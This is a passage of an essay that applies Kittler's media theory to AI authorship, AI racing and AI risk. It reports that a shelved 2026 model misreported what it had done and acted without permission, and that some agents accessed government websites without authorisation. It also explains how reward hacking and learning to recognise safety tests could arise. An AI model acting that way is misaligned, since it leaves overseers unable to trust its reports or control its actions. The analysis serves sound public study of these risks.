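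The trial is good evidence that AI speeds up drafting, which leaves checking as a larger share of the work. It is weak evidence against keyboards, since ChatGPT then took only typed prompts. The fall in typists' jobs is also weak evidence, because professionals can do their own typing, and Hua describes how personal computers led them to do so. The history also fits the theory badly. Hua reserves "dissolution" for cases in which people stop performing a function because AI takes it over, but counts the change from handwriting to typing as a dissolution, although people still produced the text themselves.

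In the preprint, Hua disagrees with Kittler about "so-called Man". If, as Kittler holds, the human subject is a product of media, then the person who checks an AI's output is a product of the keyboard era, and the next discourse network will redefine "judgement". Hua replies that the ability to assess a text and take responsibility for it is older than the keyboard and will outlast it. Hua then raises a Kittlerian objection, that an ability which survives every change of medium is just the kind of humanist assumption Kittler wanted to explain away. Hua concedes that the objection has force and makes a narrower claim, that media shape human agency but do not account for all of it, and that someone must always check the records, because a machine's output becomes an institutional record only when a human who can answer for it endorses it.

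One can accept Kittler's history of the typewriter without accepting his view of the human subject. The history covers how people wrote and what they expected of authors, but it doesn't show that media produce the ability to judge a sentence. Nietzsche could reject a bad line whether he had written it with a pen or on his Danish typewriter. The history doesn't show that this ability is independent of media either, and Hua admits that the question remains open.

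The narrower claim also has problems. Banks and hospitals keep many automatic entries that no person has individually approved. Hua also cites failures of accountability in organisations that treated AI output as if it needed no review. These failures are a reason to check the output, but they do not show that the checker has to be human. A better reason for wanting a human is that a person, unlike a model, can lose a licence or pay damages. That reason depends on laws and professional rules, which are part of a discourse network as Kittler defined it. He could therefore accept that today's network requires a person to sign, while denying that every possible network must.

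### Who answers for the text

People often answer for words they did not write, so someone may still be responsible for a text even if no human writes any more. In the offices where the typewriter first spread, a manager might tell a secretary to send a customer a polite refusal and then sign whatever the secretary wrote. If the letter promised a refund by mistake, the customer would hold the firm responsible, not the secretary.

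Hamel suspects that scholars will face a similar arrangement, in which the model supplies the ideas and people become its editors, checking references and connections. Other theorists hope that AI will take over routine work and free scholars for creative tasks. Hamel holds that before machine-written text enters a library, someone must take responsibility for both the links between tokens and the larger argument. Academic institutions have largely taken the same view. Many journals now refuse to list a chatbot as an author because software cannot take responsibility for a paper, so the case that struck Hiller did not become the norm. Bajohr notes that Germany's main research funder, the DFG, allows generative AI in applications if applicants disclose it.

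A signature means less when the signer could not realistically have checked the text. The manager could read the letter in a minute and knew what it was supposed to say. Someone who gets forty generated pages may need longer to check them than it would have taken to write them, and may sign anyway. Hua proposes software that shows which passages a model contributed, links each claim to its evidence and makes the user stop and judge before approving. This would help with errors in a particular document but would not change the model's tendency to make them. Hiller complains that users have no say in training. Since only the developer can change the model, it is unfair to leave all the responsibility with the signer.

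All of this assumes that readers care who wrote a text. Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, suspects that they may stop caring. Readers normally expect an unknown text to come from a human who wants to say something. He gives the example of a computer-generated Christmas poem that Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, published in a youth magazine in 1960 under the name "electronus". One reader complained about modern poets, another felt there was "something behind it", and only one recognised that a computer had written it. Bajohr expects LLMs to replace this trust with constant doubt. He thinks people cannot live with that doubt for ever and may eventually read texts as authorless by default, attending only to their content. This change may take longer in literature, where authors matter more.

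This is speculation, as he says, and it is more plausible for some kinds of text than for others. Few people need to know who wrote a product description, but a patient who has followed a wrong dose in a medical note needs to know who approved it, even if everyone has stopped asking who wrote it. Kittler's history suggests that lawmakers help settle such questions along with readers, since Prussian copyright law helped define the author of 1800. Today's lawmakers would have to decide whether the user, the employer or the developer is liable for a generated text. Kittler's theory can describe how such a rule would change what counts as an author, but it offers no grounds for deciding which of the three should be liable.

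## What Kittler's theory says about AI risk

Kittler never set out a theory of AI risk. His most directly relevant idea is escalation, a model of media history in which rival technologies drive each other's development. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear that competing companies will build it faster than anyone can make it safe, and escalation could explain why this might happen.

### How escalation works

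*Friedrich A. Kittler* (Heilmann and Schröter, 2024), a German journal article, reconstructs Kittler's model of media history from his writings of the 1980s and 1990s. Kittler thought that a new technology answers an existing one, whereas histories of media often assume that people want to communicate and keep inventing better ways to do it. Analogue television, for example, refreshed its picture 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in North America. Engineers chose these rates to match the local mains current and avoid interference, not because viewers' eyes differed.

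Most of Kittler's examples are military, and his favourite is the Second World War. Armies directed their forces by radio, but anyone with a receiver could listen in, so the Germans enciphered their messages on the Enigma, a machine with a typewriter keyboard. It had too many possible settings to try by hand, so the British built machines to search them. Kittler saw the computer as the outcome of this contest, because a universal machine can take the place of any other, including the enemy's. He held that one machine can beat another if it has all the other's algorithms and more. He wrote that this decided the war, which he described as simply a contest between two typewriters.

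That is an exaggeration. The machines that searched Enigma settings were electromechanical and built only for that job, while Colossus, which was electronic, was used against a different German cipher. Turing had also devised the universal machine before the war, to settle a question in logic. The war explains the funding and urgency behind early computers better than it explains the idea of the computer. But Kittler is right that radio created a need for ciphers and ciphers created a need for codebreaking machines, though no one planned the whole sequence.

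Heilmann and Schröter add that market competition also drives escalation. Intel and AMD, they note, are still in an arms race over smaller, faster and less power-hungry circuits, as are chip manufacturers. They explain the boom in machine learning in a similar way. Networked computers produced more data than people could look through, which created the need for machine learning and supplied the examples it learns from. This explanation doesn't require war, and they use it against Kittler's claim that all artificial intelligence begins and ends in war. Since they wrote this in May 2023, LLMs have added to this data, and people use other LLMs to cope with it, as in Bajohr's example of the email that one model expands and another shortens.

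Their other present-day case is encryption. Some common methods are safe because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could, in theory, recover them much faster. Cryptographers started work on replacements before anyone had a quantum computer capable of the attack, and Heilmann and Schröter expect special chips to follow because the new methods run more slowly. So a technology that people expect but don't yet have can also set off escalation. This is relevant to AI because companies and governments respond to what they think their rivals will build.

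Kittler's theory implies that rivalry between AI companies determines how fast they develop new models, whether or not anyone planned or wanted it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2, made by its competitor Anthropic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead on a test of multistep professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. The comparison shows how closely the companies watch each other, but not that rivalry alone determines the speed of development, since customers also want better and cheaper models.

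An economist would explain the race through the choices of the people in it. Suppose two companies would both prefer to slow down together, but each carries on because it expects to lose customers and staff if it slows down alone. Kittler's model leaves out these preferences. This matters in practice because the companies might slow down if they trusted each other or if a government required both to do so. If technologies developed only in response to one another, there would be nobody to make such an agreement.

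### Skynet and indifferent machines

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is a military computer network that becomes self-aware, treats the people trying to switch it off as enemies and starts a nuclear war against them. Kittler's language can remind readers of Skynet. In the preface to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, published two years after the first film, he writes that artificial intelligences carry data away "to nameless high commands".

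Winthrop-Young gave a less dramatic picture in a 2012 conversation with the literary scholar Eva Horn, which *Franz Kafka's "Das Urteil" (1913) as Media History* (2025) quotes. He said of the machines, "They do their own stuff on their own level, just as we do ours." Skynet organises everything it does around defeating people, whereas in Kittler's story people drop out of the exchange. Kittler made this point in two interviews that appear in the journal article *"Alle Apparate abschalten." Conceiving Love and Technology with Heidegger And Kittler*. In 2002 he said that the internet exists so that computers can connect to computers, and that users "can be plugged in, but don't have to be". The following year he said that people were coming to respond to the demands of their machines.

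The two stories suggest different dangers. Someone who fears Skynet will look for a machine with hostile plans and keep it away from weapons, but machines that bypass people can do damage without any plans. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes, and trading programs reacting to one another's orders deepened the fall. If AI systems come to decide on loans, prices or military targets among themselves, people may likewise be unable to follow or correct them in time. Kittler did not describe this risk, but it fits his theory better than a robot uprising does. Many AI safety researchers also reject the idea of a hostile machine, but the system they fear still pursues a goal and harms people who are in its way, whereas Kittler's machines need no goal.

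The Kafka essay, an article in literary studies, applies this idea of AI to a story from 1913. Georg, a young businessman, has been writing letters to a friend in Russia. His father condemns him to death by drowning and then collapses. Georg lets himself fall from a bridge as an endless stream of traffic crosses it. In the essay's reading, Georg represents writing and his father represents cinema, the newer medium that defeats it. Kafka's word for the traffic, *Verkehr*, can also mean communication, and the essay connects the traffic with AI as a "mostly indifferent medial entity". The traffic does not push Georg off the bridge, and at most a passing bus covers the sound of his fall.

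This deliberately anachronistic reading illustrates Kittler's idea but gives no reason to believe it. As evidence that people cannot understand AI, the essay cites a Google search that returned dozens of pages agreeing that they don't. The researchers who traced and edited parts of a model's weights have already shown that people can understand some of how the model works.

Wolfgang Ernst, a media theorist at the Humboldt University, where Kittler also taught, would rather do without such stories. In *Radikal medienarchäologische Erdung von 'Künstlicher Intelligenz'*, a collection of unpublished German scripts whose topics include superintelligence, he calls instead for analysis of what the machine does. He criticizes a recent opera about Turing in which a character called Madame KI, or Madam AI, begs Turing to let her out of his head into the world. She tells him that he has a "decision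 problem", as if he were indecisive. The real decision problem is whether a mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable, and Turing proved that none can. Ernst also watches for writers dropping the quotation marks around a word like "intelligence", because the metaphor then becomes a claim that machines and minds are equivalent.

Applied to superintelligence, Kittler's approach would mean asking which operations a system performs, and on what hardware, before asking what it might want. This is a useful check on vague fears, but it does not remove the danger. A guided missile can hit its target even though an engineer can describe it without saying that it wants anything.

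### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, a decision that is hard to explain by escalation alone. It had released GPT-6 Astra early in September and two more models the week before, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The new model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes two ways it was worse. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued working without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Both faults meet Ernst's test, because researchers can compare a model's report with a log of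 its actions without assuming that it has a mind.

OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. On 17 November, fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published that day, has a section on deception.

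The September decision counts against the idea that technologies develop only in response to one another. People at OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results against a standard they had chosen, and gave up a planned launch while their rivals' products stayed on sale. A defender of Kittler could reply that little changed, because the failed safety tests only gave OpenAI's engineers another technical problem to solve. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff reports, it expected its future models to be even more capable. It went without its new flagship for seven weeks, then advertised the next one by citing its lead over a competitor.

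This reply makes the theory too easy to defend. If a release and a refusal to release both confirm escalation, the theory predicts nothing. A testable version would be that no leading developer can stay behind for long while its rivals advance. It would be wrong if one did so for several years and remained in business. Fifty days is too short to test this, and the timing alone does not show whether competition or better test results decided the November date.

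### Restraint, harm and unwanted goals

The charge that Kittler is a determinist matters more for AI risk, because if technology determines what happens, there is little point in regulating it. Heilmann and Schröter suggest a milder view, on which a medium can be both contingent and compelling. Email did not have to be invented, but hardly anyone can now avoid it. This view leaves room for regulation, especially before people depend on a technology.

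Military history also contains more restraint than Kittler's model does. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles, partly because each new defence would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles. The treaty held back one part of the escalation until the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI training run would be harder for inspectors to spot than a missile site, although it helps that a few companies own most of the chips.

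Kittler could treat such a treaty as part of a discourse network, in which AI law might shape AI as copyright law shaped the author. But he could then no longer say that technologies develop only in response to one another. He would also have to give up that claim if he added market competition to his theory, because markets depend on laws about property and liability, which governments can change.

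If the human subject is only a product of media, it is also unclear who suffers the harm. People who warn that humanity may lose control of AI assume that humanity has control now, but Kittler would have denied that "so-called Man" ever had it. This is a fair challenge to loose talk about "humanity", and anyone who uses the word has to specify whose control is at stake. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the user's control was at stake, because the model took steps the user had not approved. Kittler's theory can describe both the user, as a position in a network with the power to give or refuse permission, and how a person might lose that position.

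Kittler has more trouble saying why the loss would be bad. His best defense is that he rejected only a philosophical idea of the human, and that living people feel pain whatever media they use. He sometimes took their side. *"Alle Apparate abschalten"* quotes a 2001 passage in which he wrote scornfully of a software billionaire who had told his programmers to treat users like computers, since both were programmable. The scorn makes sense only if people deserve better. But Kittler himself held that people run on programs, and his theory does not explain what they deserve or why.

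His theory also does not explain why a trained system would pursue goals that its developers did not want. AI safety researchers look for the explanation in how the system was trained. For example, developers might reward a model whenever a grader marks a task as complete. If the grader does not check carefully, a false report of success earns the same reward as real success, and a model that never stops to ask permission may finish more tasks. Training then strengthens both habits, although nobody intended either. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example, since NPR reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Escalation can explain why a company would want a more persistent model, but not why persistence might bring dishonesty.

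Kittler comes closest to this problem in his account of Turing's test. A machine that improves whenever the judge catches it learns to escape detection, which is different from learning to think like a person. Safety tests could have a similar effect. If a developer retrains a model until the tests no longer catch it lying, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise a test. Testers would then need subtler tests, and tests and models could keep growing more sophisticated in response to each other, as ciphers and codebreaking methods do. Kittler's theory describes this contest well, but only evidence from outside the tests, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use or the computations inside it, could show whether the model had become honest or had learned to recognise tests.
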